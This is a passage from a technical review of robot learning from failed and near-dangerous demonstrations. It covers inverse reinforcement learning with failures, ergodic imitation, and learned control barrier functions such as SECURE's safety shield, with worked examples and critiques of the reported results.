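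People used virtual-reality controllers to try to grasp a cuboid 120 times and a mug 120 times. A physics simulator labelled 33 of the cuboid attempts and 44 of the mug attempts as failures. The error was the difference between the rewards along the learned motions and those along successful human ones. Given twice as many successes as failures, the better version of the method had errors of 0.72 per cent for the cuboid and 2.44 per cent for the mug. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which received only the successes and therefore a third fewer demonstrations, had errors of 7.15 and 8.42 per cent. The best competing method, which also uses failures, had errors of 1.15 and 5.19 per cent.

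The share of failures also affected the error. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, the error for the mug was 3.95 per cent when half were failures, 2.44 per cent when a third were, and 2.53 per cent when a fifth were.

These errors depend on a reward that Xie and colleagues defined by hand. It gives 0.02 points inside the region spanned by the final positions of successful grasps, 0.01 inside the region spanned by their earlier positions, and −0.01 elsewhere. A slightly misplaced grasp can lie inside the first region and receive the full 0.02 points. The researchers do not report how often grasps succeeded, so the results show closer imitation of the successes but not how often the robot would have dropped the mug.

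### Different meanings of "failure"

In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) train a learner without successful demonstrations. Their method is for tasks that rarely give any reward, where the learner seldom finds out whether it is improving. A neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's current behaviour from recorded failures. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher for behaviour unlike the failures. At every step, the learner receives log D multiplied by a weight, plus any reward from the task. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.11 at D = 0.9 and 2.30 at D = 0.1. A further term favours actions that the algorithm estimates to be better than average.

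The failures came from a policy that acted at random, and people with a basic understanding of each task judged them. In the simulated walking tasks Humanoid and Walker2D, the best version of Wu and Cao's method scored 5,595 and 4,944, against 3,018 and 3,366 for a method that learns from expert demonstrations. However, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did better without the failures on two of the six tasks, scoring 1,697 against 1,350 on one and 125,179 against 98,274 on the other. Wu and Cao acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a failure and that fatigue impairs their judgement. Unlike IRLF, their method has no constraint to match successes. If the failures made progress on the task, the method penalises that progress, and only the task's own reward offsets the penalty.

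*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses imperfect demonstrators with a different kind of label. Each demonstrator has a number ε, the most by which their total reward may fall short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover rewards whose best policy is also optimal under the true reward, even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

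They tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a language model on demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method.

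But ε only sets a minimum for how good a demonstrator is, so it can't represent a failure label, which marks an attempt as bad. Under the scaling that Kim and colleagues use, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so a demonstrator with ε = 1 rules out nothing. Failures could enter through an optional constraint that one demonstrator must score higher than another by a given amount. Without such additions, the set always includes a reward that is the same everywhere, and so is indifferent to any hazard. Kim and colleagues avoid this reward by choosing one that separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.

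*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) treats mistakes by the learner, rather than by a demonstrator, as failures. The researchers trained small language models to produce less toxic text, then tried to infer the reward behind that training from 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before the training and one from after. A failure is a pair that the inferred reward ranks the wrong way round or scores almost equally, and the algorithm then requires a wider gap between the two scores. Models trained on the inferred reward produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for rewards from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the true reward.

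Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter demands shrink the set of acceptable rewards. A smaller set need not be closer to the truth, though they conclude that the result is both less ambiguous and more faithful. In their table, the version that found the failures from its own scores was further from the true reward (0.850 and 0.822) than the ordinary methods were (0.686 and 0.709), although they write that it had the lowest error. The distances improved, to 0.669 and 0.628, only when true toxicity labels identified the failures.

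## Subtracting failed demonstrations from successful ones

IRLF learns separate reward weights from successes and failures, and a planner must then turn them into behaviour. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) turns each demonstration into a map of how much time it spent in each part of the state space, then adds the maps of the successes and subtracts those of the failures. A controller tries to make the robot spend its time in proportion to the combined map. A motion that does this exactly is ergodic with respect to the combined map.

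The map leaves out the order of events. *Ergodic LfD* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues), another version of the paper, explains that the demonstrations therefore need not have the same duration or be aligned in time, as they must be for Hertel and Ahmadzadeh's method.

### From a recording to a map

The method describes each map as a sum of waves. For a state made up of n numbers x_1 to x_n, each wave has the form

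F_k(x) = (1/h_k) Π cos(k_i π x_i / L_i)

where the product runs over the n numbers, L_i is the range of x_i, k_i is the number of half-waves across that range, and h_k is a normalising constant. A demonstration lasting T seconds has one coefficient for each wave, which is the wave's average value along the recording:

c_k = (1/T) ∫ F_k(x(t)) dt

The wave with k = 1 is positive on the left half of a straight track and negative on the right half, so its coefficient is positive for someone who stayed on the left. IRLF also averages features over each attempt, but a designer has to choose those features.

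The coefficients of the combined map are a weighted sum over the demonstrations j:

φ_k = Σ w_j c_k,j

The weight w_j is positive for a success and negative for a failure. To compare a planned path with the map, the controller computes the path's own coefficients c_k and then the ergodic metric:

ε = Σ Λ_k |c_k − φ_k|², with Λ_k = 1/(1 + ‖k‖²)^((n+1)/2)

A lower ε means a closer match. The controller uses a model of the dynamics to find actions that minimise ε plus a penalty on control effort. It plans a limited time ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again, which is called model predictive control.

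### An example with four regions

Suppose a delivery robot can be in four regions of equal size: the start, a passage, a spill and the goal. The successful attempts went through the passage. The failed ones moved slowly through the passage, slid into the spill and got stuck. The table gives the share of time spent in each region and two ways of combining the maps.

| Map | Start | Passage | Spill | Goal |
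|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.5 × successes − 0.5 × failures | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 × uniform map − failures | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the goal's value has increased and the spill's value is −0.15. A robot can't spend a negative amount of time in the spill, so the closest it can get to that value is to stay out of the spill entirely.

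The last row uses only failures. Subtracting them from nothing would give a map with no positive value anywhere, although the robot has to be somewhere. Kalinowska and colleagues therefore add a uniform map, which gives every region the same share, so that the result can be read as a distribution of time. (The uniform map changes only the coefficient of the flat wave, k = 0, which is the same for every path. It makes the target meaningful, but by the formula for ε it does not change which path matches best.)

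Failures alone would suggest that the robot should spend 20 per cent of its time in the spill and none in the passage. The failed attempts included more time in the passage than in the spill, so subtracting them reduces the passage's share more. Only the successful demonstrations show that the passage is harmless.

### Balancing a pole

The largest data set came from an earlier study in which 24 people moved a simulated cart sideways to try to swing up and balance a pole hinged to it. Each person made three sets of 30 attempts, and each attempt lasted 30 seconds. An attempt counted as a success if the pole ever came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of upright while turning at less than 0.75 radians per second.

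For each person, Kalinowska and colleagues took three positive demonstrations from the best attempts in the last set and three negative ones from the failures in the first set. The controller that learned from both kept the pole up for longer than the one that learned from successes alone (p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷). It also came closer to the ideal map, which has all its weight on a motionless, upright pole (p = 0.003). The successes-only controller came closer to the ideal map than the people's own demonstrations did (p = 0.002), but it did not clearly keep the pole up for longer (p = 0.06).

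According to the abstract, combined demonstrations convey more than "the same amount of just positive demonstrations", but the cart-pole comparison does not appear to have used equal amounts. The combined maps used three successes and three failures, while the successes-only example, from one participant, used three demonstrations. If the other participants' successes-only maps also used three, some of the improvement could come from having twice as much data. A third condition with six successes would have separated the effect of including failures from the effect of having more data.

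The failures probably helped by reducing the map's weight on the pole's starting position, and this effect has little to do with danger. Every attempt starts with the pole hanging down, so even good successes include time in that position, and a controller following a map of successes alone would aim to spend time there too. The pole hangs down for longer in failures, so subtracting them removes much of this weight and makes the upright position stand out. This may also explain why three failures alone were enough to learn the task in one example, although the pole took about 20 seconds to come upright. Kalinowska and colleagues consider learning from failures alone impractical for most tasks.

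### Reaching and cleaning

The other two tests used a simulated Franka robot arm with seven joints. The researchers recorded demonstrations by using a keyboard to steer its hand at a fixed height above a table.

In the reaching task, the hand had to get to a target without hitting an obstacle. Thirteen positive demonstrations, each 10 to 15 seconds long, produced a map with a clear peak at the target but only a faint dip at the obstacle. Adding three negative demonstrations made the dip much clearer. The combined data set was again larger, with 16 demonstrations instead of 13. The paper's evidence is an example path for each map, and it gives no success rates.

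Table cleaning provides a fairer comparison. The hand had to wipe the table around an object. The researchers ran the controller ten times per condition from random starting positions. A run scored zero if the hand came too near the object. Otherwise, its score was the share of the table the hand visited, measured on a 5 × 5 grid.

| Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 positive | Some collisions |
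| 2 negative | Very few collisions, but low coverage |
| 3 positive and 2 negative | No failures, median score 100% |

Here the combined condition had as many demonstrations as the positive condition but less recorded time, because the negative demonstrations lasted 18 to 25 seconds and the positive ones 40 to 50. So in this task the negative demonstrations helped more than the two positive ones they replaced, though ten runs without a failure are too few to rule out a substantial collision rate.

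Cleaning suits the method unusually well because success means distributing time over an area. The negative demonstrations can also be unusually informative, because they can be deliberate examples of what not to do. Kalinowska and colleagues suggest circling an obstacle repeatedly without reaching the target. Someone who does this spends most of the recording in the region to avoid. A real accident is usually much briefer. If a 12-second attempt ends with 0.2 seconds of contact, more than 98 per cent of what the method subtracts comes from the movement before contact.

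### Little time is different from no time

A low value on the map means that the robot should spend little time in a region, not that it must never enter. The difference matters when even a brief visit causes damage, as when a car hits a wall.

Suppose the delivery robot can also drive straight through the spill. It takes 1 second to leave the start, then either 3 seconds to cross the passage or 1 second to cross the spill, and spends the rest of its plan at the goal. The table compares each route with the map that combines successes and failures. For simplicity, it sums the squared differences between the shares of time without weighting them by Λ_k.

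| Length of plan | Error via the passage | Error via the spill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| 5 seconds | 0.485 | 0.185 |

On the same map, the robot takes the passage with a 10-second plan but drives through the spill with a 5-second plan. In the 5-second plan, the time gained at the goal outweighs the error from one second in the wrong place.

Giving failures more weight does not solve this. With 3 × successes − 2 × failures, the spill falls to −0.60, but the passage also drops below zero, to −0.10, because the failed attempts' time there counts against it even though nothing went wrong there. The 5-second plan still goes through the spill, with an error of 1.46 against 2.54.

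Speed makes the problem worse if the map covers only positions. A hand that crosses an object at 1 metre per second adds a tenth as much time to the forbidden region as one moving at 10 centimetres per second, although it hits the object harder.

The ergodic metric also gives less weight to small hazards. In two dimensions, the weight Λ_k is about 130 times smaller for a wave with five half-waves along each axis than for a wave with a single half-wave along one axis. If the controller uses at most five half-waves per axis, the narrowest half-wave on a table 1 metre wide is 20 centimetres. An object 5 centimetres wide then appears as a shallow dip several times its real width.

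Some failures don't show up in the combined map. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, advise against ergodic control when the order of steps is critical, for example when one component must go in before another becomes accessible. If a failed assembly visited the same positions for the same lengths of time as a successful one, but in the wrong order, their maps would be identical and the robot would learn nothing from subtracting one from the other.

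### Later work on bad demonstrations

The idea of avoiding a bad demonstrator's states slightly predates ergodic imitation. In *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a learner maximises an ordinary reward while trying to make its distribution of visited states as different as possible from the demonstrator's. Because the reward defines the task, the demonstrations only have to show what to avoid.

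Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, come closest to the original subtraction. Their method, ContraDICE, learns entirely from recordings, without trying anything out. It looks for the policy that minimises

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad)

where d describes how often the policy takes each action in each state, and d_good and d_bad do the same for the two kinds of demonstrator. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Subtracting a divergence could create many false minima, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex in d, and so has none, if α is at most 1. Bad demonstrations must therefore count no more than good ones.

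They tested it on 18 data sets from simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each had one trajectory labelled as expert, a small set labelled as bad, and a much larger unlabelled set containing a few more expert trajectories. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert about 100, the method averaged 78.8 without the bad data and 94.1 with it. The gain varied widely. The score rose from 34.5 to 92.1 on one data set for moving an object with a simulated hand, but only from 104.7 to 105.0 on one for opening a door. An older method, which they adapted in a simple way to use the same bad data, scored only 9.2. In the walking tasks, the bad demonstrations came from random or mediocre policies, so these scores measure skill rather than how well the method avoids accidents. *DualCOIL* presents the same formulation and appears to be a later version of this work.

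In principle the KL divergence is stricter than the ergodic metric, because it becomes infinite if the policy ever enters a state that the good demonstrator never visits. This effectively bans all such states, including harmless ones. In practice ContraDICE trains classifiers to estimate how much more common each state and action is in one data set than in another, and because these estimates are finite, the states are penalized rather than banned. The credit assignment problem also remains. When α = 1, the objective becomes an ordinary reward, ln(d_good/d_bad). For states alone, this gives the harmless passage in the four-region example a negative reward of ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51.

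Other recent methods need no labelled successes, but they still need information about what the policy should do. *UNIQ* (2024) learns from undesired demonstrations and an unlabelled set that contains some good behaviour. Versions trained on the undesired demonstrations alone performed inconsistently and failed to learn a correct policy. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) also addresses the case with no expert data. Its objective is based on maximum entropy, which favours spreading behaviour widely, much as the uniform map does. It also adds unlabelled data.

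In 2026 some researchers examined which parts of a failure to use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticizes methods that treat every step of a failed attempt as equally undesirable. Its method, CHALIDE, applies the penalty only where it detects that the attempt diverged. For the delivery robot, this would be the turn into the spill, not the earlier steps. But an attempt may diverge well before failure becomes unavoidable. In the wall example, the successful drivers began braking gently 30 metres away, so the failed driver diverged from them there but could still have stopped by braking at 10 metres. Miyamoto and colleagues instead select among whole demonstrations, using differences in a neural network's attention patterns to judge which failures are useful.

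*Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on ergodic imitation but uses only expert demonstrations, not failed ones. If an obstacle blocks the demonstrated route, the target distribution spreads out so that the robot explores nearby, then contracts to draw the robot back to the route once it has passed the obstacle. The robot therefore deals with obstacles when it meets them and does not learn in advance which region to avoid.

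### Formal properties and separate safety sets

Kalinowska and colleagues claim that ergodic imitation has three formal properties: its cost function is convex, the robot's behaviour converges to the map over time, and a designer can specify safety sets with barrier functions.

The convexity applies to distributions of time, not to the commands a robot must choose. A robot's dynamics restrict which distributions it can produce, and Sun and colleagues note that many paths can be local minima of the ergodic metric.

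Convergence means that the share of time spent in each region approaches the share on the map as time goes to infinity. Kalinowska and colleagues explain that a pole with an ideal map could still fall occasionally, even as the share of time it spends upright approaches 100 per cent. Suppose it falls for one second at 1, 4, 9, 16 seconds and so on. It falls 60 times in the first hour, which is 1.7 per cent of the time. After 100 hours the share is down to 0.17 per cent, but the pole has fallen 600 times and will keep falling. If each fall were a collision, convergence would not prevent further collisions.

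Only the barrier functions could keep the robot out of a region altogether. Kalinowska and colleagues attribute this property to standard model predictive control rather than to ergodic control. The designer has to specify the safety set separately, and subtracting failed demonstrations does not produce it.

In their review, Sun and colleagues, two of whom worked on ergodic imitation, also treat safety as something added to ergodic control. They write that ergodic control can take a robot into dangerous configurations because it penalises leaving areas underexplored. A safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition, but these corrections worsen the robot's coverage, so they recommend including the condition when planning the path. *Safety-Critical Ergodic Exploration in Cluttered Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2022) does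 this for drones flying among obstacles.

A barrier condition still needs a function that describes the safe region. On the project page *Learning Information-based Task Representations*, Prabhakar presents a separate algorithm that learns such a function from suboptimal and failed demonstrations and uses it as a safety filter.

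## Learning a barrier function from people's demonstrations

Control engineers usually write a filter's barrier function by hand. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, did this for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, two driving tasks where the safety condition can conflict with the driving goal. But *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that barrier functions are generally difficult to derive analytically. Several groups have therefore tried to learn them from demonstrations, including failed and nearly dangerous ones.

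### How the limit on falling keeps a system safe

A barrier function h gives each state a number, which works like a safety margin. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in the states to avoid. It must also meet a fall condition: in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (Some definitions replace αh with another increasing function of h that is zero at zero.)

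With α = 1 per second, h may fall by at most 10 per second when it is 10 and at most 1 per second when it is 1, so the allowed rate shrinks as h approaches zero. If h starts at 10, it is still at least about 3.7 after one second and about 0.07 after five, and it never reaches zero. A system that starts with a positive h and always takes an action that satisfies the condition therefore never enters the region where h is negative.

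The safety filter enforces the condition while the system runs. In the standard form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter takes a proposed action u₀ and carries out the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h · (f + Bu) ≥ −αh

Here f + Bu is the rate at which the state changes, where f is the part that doesn't depend on the action and Bu is the part that does. Multiplying this rate by the slope ∇h gives the rate of change of h. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

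For the car heading towards a wall, h = d − v²/10 is a barrier function. When the car brakes at u m/s², h changes at −v(1 − u/5) metres per second. Full braking (u = 5) makes this zero, so an acceptable action always exists while h ≥ 0. The filter has to ensure that u is at least 5(1 − αh/v). At 10 m/s, that gives the following minimum braking:

| Distance from the wall | h | Minimum braking, α = 1 | Minimum braking, α = 5 |
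|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | none | none |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 12 m | 2 | 4.0 m/s² | none |
| 11 m | 1 | 4.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large α lets the driver act freely until just before the last possible moment. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters* describes the same choice for systems that act in discrete time steps, where h may fall by at most a fraction s of its value per step. With s = 1, the filter only prevents h from becoming negative at the next step. With s close to 0, it slows the system long before h would become negative.

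The distance d also has the right sign everywhere outside the wall, but it is not a barrier function for this car. When the car is 8 metres from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s, d falls at 10 m/s. The barrier condition with α = 1 limits that rate to 8 m/s, and braking cannot slow the car instantly. d would be a valid barrier function for a different machine, such as a robot that can set its speed directly, because the robot could slow to 8 m/s or stop at once.

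### Slack for the harmless part of a failure

Prabhakar and Billard's algorithm learns h from whole attempts labeled as successes or failures. It starts with the crude assumption that every recorded point of a success is safe and every recorded point of a failure is unsafe, including the failure's harmless beginning. These labels contradict each other where a success and a failure pass through the same point.

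To resolve the contradiction, each point i of a failed attempt gets a slack variable ξ_i, an amount by which h may exceed its target there. In outline, with targets of 0.5 and −0.5, the algorithm looks for a smooth function h with as little total slack as possible, such that

h(x) ≥ 0.5 at every point x of a success

h(x_i) ≤ −0.5 + ξ_i, with ξ_i ≥ 0, at every point x_i of a failure

and h meets the fall condition at the demonstrated points.

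At a point that both successes and failures visited, h must be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5 + ξ_i, so the slack ξ_i must be at least 1. At a point that only failures visited, the slack can be zero and h can be negative. The slack variables therefore provide the credit assignment, because they are large for parts of a failed attempt that were probably harmless and zero for parts to avoid.

The smoothness of h extends this to nearby points. If h can change by at most 5 per metre, a failed point 10 centimetres from a successful one has an h of at least 0 and needs a slack of at least 0.5. At 20 centimetres it needs none. This helps when demonstrations never coincide exactly. But if an obstacle lies 5 centimetres from a successful path, h must be at least 0.25 at the point of contact, and the filter will treat the collision as safe. The labels do not determine how steep h should be allowed to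 be.

Giving slack only to the failures makes sense, because a success shows that failure was avoidable from every state it passed through, while a failed attempt may have passed through states from which failure was still avoidable. This argument requires the state to include everything that affects whether failure can be avoided. If the recordings leave out whether the road was wet, for example, a successful stop on a dry road marks a state as safe even though a car on a wet road could not stop from it.

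Slack can't correct a wrong unsafe label if no successful demonstration passed near that state. The car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, which appears only in a crash, would still count as unsafe even though full braking would prevent the crash. For a safety filter, treating a safe state as unsafe is usually better than the reverse, but enough of these mistakes could stop a wheelchair user from getting through a doorway.

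### Does this give a guarantee?

Prabhakar and Billard say assistive robots need safety guarantees that prevent repeated failures, and they present their algorithm as a response to that need. Their evidence comes from a simulation with a single obstacle, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. The simulated task is also easier than controlling a real wheelchair in two ways that affect their claim about safety.

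The simulated robot could stop at once, which makes the unsafe set the same as the failure set. It also makes the fall condition trivial to meet, because h does not change when the robot stands still, and any function then satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. The algorithm imposes the condition only at demonstrated points, so a learned function could violate it between them. A car with limited brakes could then reach a state with a positive h and no acceptable action. The test could not have revealed this problem, because its robot always had an acceptable action. To ensure that the condition also holds between points, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, require the points to lie close together relative to how quickly the function can change, which lets them prove that a learned barrier is valid.

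Prabhakar and Billard also scored the successful demonstrations in the test by their true distance from the obstacle, which a real user's recordings would not contain. They say that the method needs no prior knowledge of unsafe regions. The credit assignment uses none, but the scores contain some information about where the obstacle is. On a real wheelchair, the scores would presumably come from people. The method accepts safety rankings from users and turns them into nested regions, so that a cautious person can have a wider margin than a confident one. A simulation with exact distances does not show how well the method would work with human rankings, which are likely to be coarser and less consistent.

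*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) extends the idea of personal margins. People's preferences change as they gain experience with a robot and come to trust it, so users should be able to change the safety ratings on their old demonstrations and get an updated function. Prabhakar and Billard discuss implementation only at a high level and offer the idea as a direction for research.

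### Near-dangerous demonstrations

Some unsafe states, such as a wheelchair bumping into a door frame, happen by accident, but people shouldn't have to demonstrate ones that could seriously injure them, such as having an arm under a robot's knife. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method in which people demonstrate near-dangerous states instead. For example, to teach a robot that serves coffee, a person moves an arm around it, at distances that feel too close, while the robot stays still and holds the cup.

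Yang and colleagues require near-dangerous states to enclose the dangerous ones, so that every path from a safe state to a dangerous one passes through a near-dangerous state. A robot that never enters a near-dangerous state therefore cannot reach a dangerous one. People may make the enclosure as wide as they like, even where the expected harm is small, because SECURE is meant to accommodate each person's own idea of safety.

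SECURE needs people to demonstrate individual states that are near-dangerous, whereas Prabhakar and Billard's method needs one label per attempt and infers which states are unsafe. SECURE therefore avoids the credit assignment problem. It assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, which is wrong if somebody demonstrates carelessly.

A neural network then learns h by minimising

L = Σ max(−h(s), 0) + Σ max(h(s), 0)

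where the first sum covers the safe states and the second the near-dangerous ones. A safe state with h = 0.3 adds nothing to the loss, and one with h = −0.2 adds 0.2. For near-dangerous states the signs are reversed. The formula contains no minimum margin such as the 0.5 in the previous method, so a function that is zero everywhere would also have a loss of zero, although it would separate nothing.

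The loss also omits the fall condition. Yang and colleagues tried training h and the policy together to satisfy all the conditions, but this worked badly because the policy had to keep adjusting to a changing h. They therefore train h first, hold it fixed, and impose the fall condition only when the robot chooses an action.

### Choosing an action that passes the check

The actions come from a policy trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and uses the classifier's output as the policy's reward. For each state, the policy outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over actions.

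SECURE's shield, its version of a safety filter, draws a batch of actions from this curve. It uses a model of the dynamics to predict the next state for each action a and calculates

g(a) = (h(next state) − h(current state))/Δt + α(h(current state))

where Δt is the length of a time step. An action passes if g(a) ≥ 0, which is the fall condition for separate time steps. If more than 10 per cent of the batch passes, the shield averages the actions that passed. It carries out the average if that also passes, and otherwise the passing action closest to it. The averaging is there because an action can be safe and still useless for the task, such as backing away from a block that the robot should push.

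Sometimes the policy's bell curve is so tightly concentrated on dangerous actions that nothing in the batch passes. The shield then tries actions from the whole range, finds the direction in which h becomes negative, and widens the bell curve along that direction without moving its mean. Suppose the policy's mean action is to drive forwards at 1 m/s, with a spread of 0.05 m/s, but only speeds below 0.2 m/s are safe. Almost no actions pass at first, but about 13 per cent do once the spread has grown to 0.7 m/s. The sideways spread stays small, so the robot slows down rather than veering sideways.

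Yang and colleagues considered a simpler rule that accepts any action whose next state has a positive h. They rejected it because a fast vehicle could satisfy the rule until no action could stop the vehicle from crossing the boundary. The fall condition limits the speed of approach much earlier, but whether it does so early enough depends on α. If people mark every distance under 3 metres as near-dangerous and the network learns h = d − 3, the condition requires the car's speed to stay below α(d − 3). With α = 1, a car arriving at 10 m/s would have to start braking at 13 metres and brake at 10 m/s², twice its maximum. With α = 0.5, it would start at 23 metres and need 5 m/s², which is just possible. The labels in this example contain no information about the brakes, so the designer has to account for them when choosing α.

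In both simulated tasks, the shield always found enough passing actions, taking an average of 0.061 seconds per action in one task and 0.077 in the other. The standard deviation in the first task was 0.162 seconds, so some searches must have taken far longer than average.

### Derby cars, a knife and cups of coffee

The first task was a simulated demolition derby, where a car had to reach a target among 16 other cars moving at random. Yang and colleagues report the following results, including those from the attempt to train the barrier and policy together.

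| Method | Successful runs | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier and policy trained together | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| AIRL policy without a shield | 49.3% | 72.3% |
| SECURE | 52.3% | 3.3% |

In the main comparison, with ten random seeds, SECURE succeeded in 49.2 per cent of runs and was dangerous in 4.2 per cent, against 46.8 and 75.4 per cent for AIRL. (AIRL's figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so a run can apparently be both successful and dangerous.) The shield removed most of the danger without reducing success, though the car still failed to reach the target about half the time. Instead of having people demonstrate the near-dangerous states for this test, Yang and colleagues used a program to collect 1,024 states in which another car was closer than a set threshold. These enclose the dangerous states much more evenly than people's demonstrations are likely to.

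In another simulation, a robot arm had to push a block with a high centre of gravity without toppling it. People steered the arm by keyboard and demonstrated three ways of knocking the block over: pushing too high, too fast, or both. SECURE succeeded in 96.6 per cent of runs and never toppled the block. AIRL succeeded in 52.9 per cent and toppled it in 31.3 per cent. In this task an unsafe run is also a failed one, since the block must reach its target upright.

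Yang and colleagues tested the learned function itself on a simulated robot that controls its acceleration and must avoid a round obstacle. They trained the network on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, then compared it at 9 million states with a barrier function they had written by hand. The network misclassified 4.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and 1.9 per cent of the safe states as unsafe.

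This is a good result for so few examples, but the training labels came from the handwritten function, which takes the robot's velocity into account. The labels therefore included states in which the robot had not hit anything but was approaching too fast. A person who indicates near-dangerous states by holding an arm in place provides no such examples. The test shows that the network can reproduce a barrier function from correct labels. Yang and colleagues designed it to examine this separately from the quality of human data. The average also doesn't show where the errors are. A 4.1 per cent error spread thinly along the boundary would do little harm if α is small, but the same number of errors in one place could leave a gap that lets the robot reach the obstacle.

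In the first test on a real robot, the robot's arm cut tofu next to a person. The researchers demonstrated the task themselves and recorded 450 near-dangerous states by moving their own arms near the knife while the robot was stationary. A camera tracked the person's forearm.

| Method | Runs | Successful | Knife contact with the person's arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 10 | 7 | 10 |
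| AIRL | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| SECURE | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The difference from the other methods is too large to be chance, but the absolute risk is still uncertain. Ten runs without contact are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a contact rate of up to 26 per cent. The other methods had neither the shield nor the near-dangerous examples, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. The shield used a model of how the robot moves, which predicts the knife's next position but not where the person will move an arm.

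In the second test, 12 people who were not roboticists taught a robot to place a cup of coffee on a table. Each guided the arm through the task five times. The robot then replayed the motion and paused at four points, where the person demonstrated safe and unsafe arm positions and cup tilts. The session took less than an hour and produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person. Each participant later did 12 runs, reaching for books while the robot served the coffee, and rated the robot on questionnaires.

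The study compared barrier functions and policies learned from one person's data with those learned from everyone's. A shared policy with a personal barrier function had the highest ratings, 81.6 out of 105 for the task and 36.4 out of 42 for how safe the robot felt. A personal policy with a personal function had the lowest, 73.3 and 33.2. None of the differences was statistically significant. One participant said of a shared function that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face". Another found that a shared function made the robot so cautious that it avoided any arm it could see. These remarks illustrate why one margin might not suit everyone, but the study had no condition without a barrier function, so it can't show how much the function contributed to people's safety.

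### A gap in the enclosure

Suppose a robot hand moves across a table with a vase in the middle, and a person marks states between 10 and 15 centimetres from the vase as near-dangerous, but only on the three sides that are easy to reach. The network has no examples on the fourth side, so its value for h there depends on how it extrapolates from the rest of the data. If h is positive there, the hand can approach the vase from that side and satisfy the fall condition at every step. h can also be positive at the vase itself, because SECURE's loss includes safe and near-dangerous states but no dangerous ones.

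A complete ring can also be too thin. Yang and colleagues sent commands to their real robot five times a second. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 10 centimetres between commands, so it could go from 18 centimetres away to 8 without the shield ever checking while it is in the ring. A ring that the robot can cross between checks is not an enclosure by the definition above, but somebody demonstrating with a stationary robot can't see this.

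Yang and colleagues reduced the number of near-dangerous states in the derby, which had an effect similar to that of a gap, though they did not test a gap directly. With twice as many safe states as near-dangerous ones, 5.0 per cent of runs had collisions. With four times as many, the network classified every unsafe test state as safe, and collisions rose to 73.7 per cent, about as many as without a shield. The change was sudden, and it would be hard to notice from the robot's ordinary behaviour, because the robot reached its target at least as often as before. The exact figures need some caution, because the same table lists 37.7 per cent of safe states as classified unsafe, which is impossible if h was positive everywhere, as Yang and colleagues write. In the block-pushing task, the shield still worked at a ratio of four to one, but at ten to one the block fell in 37 per cent of runs.

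The tests with wrong labels are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues conclude that SECURE is robust to noise because flipping half of the labels left the derby's collision rate at only 5.3 per cent. But the data contained equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states. If they flipped a random half, the labels would no longer indicate which states were safe, and no algorithm could learn a boundary from them. Either they flipped the labels differently, or something besides the accuracy of h was preventing the collisions. In the block task, flipping 10 per cent of the labels led to more falls (17.0 per cent) than flipping half (3.0 per cent), which suggests large random variation between training runs.

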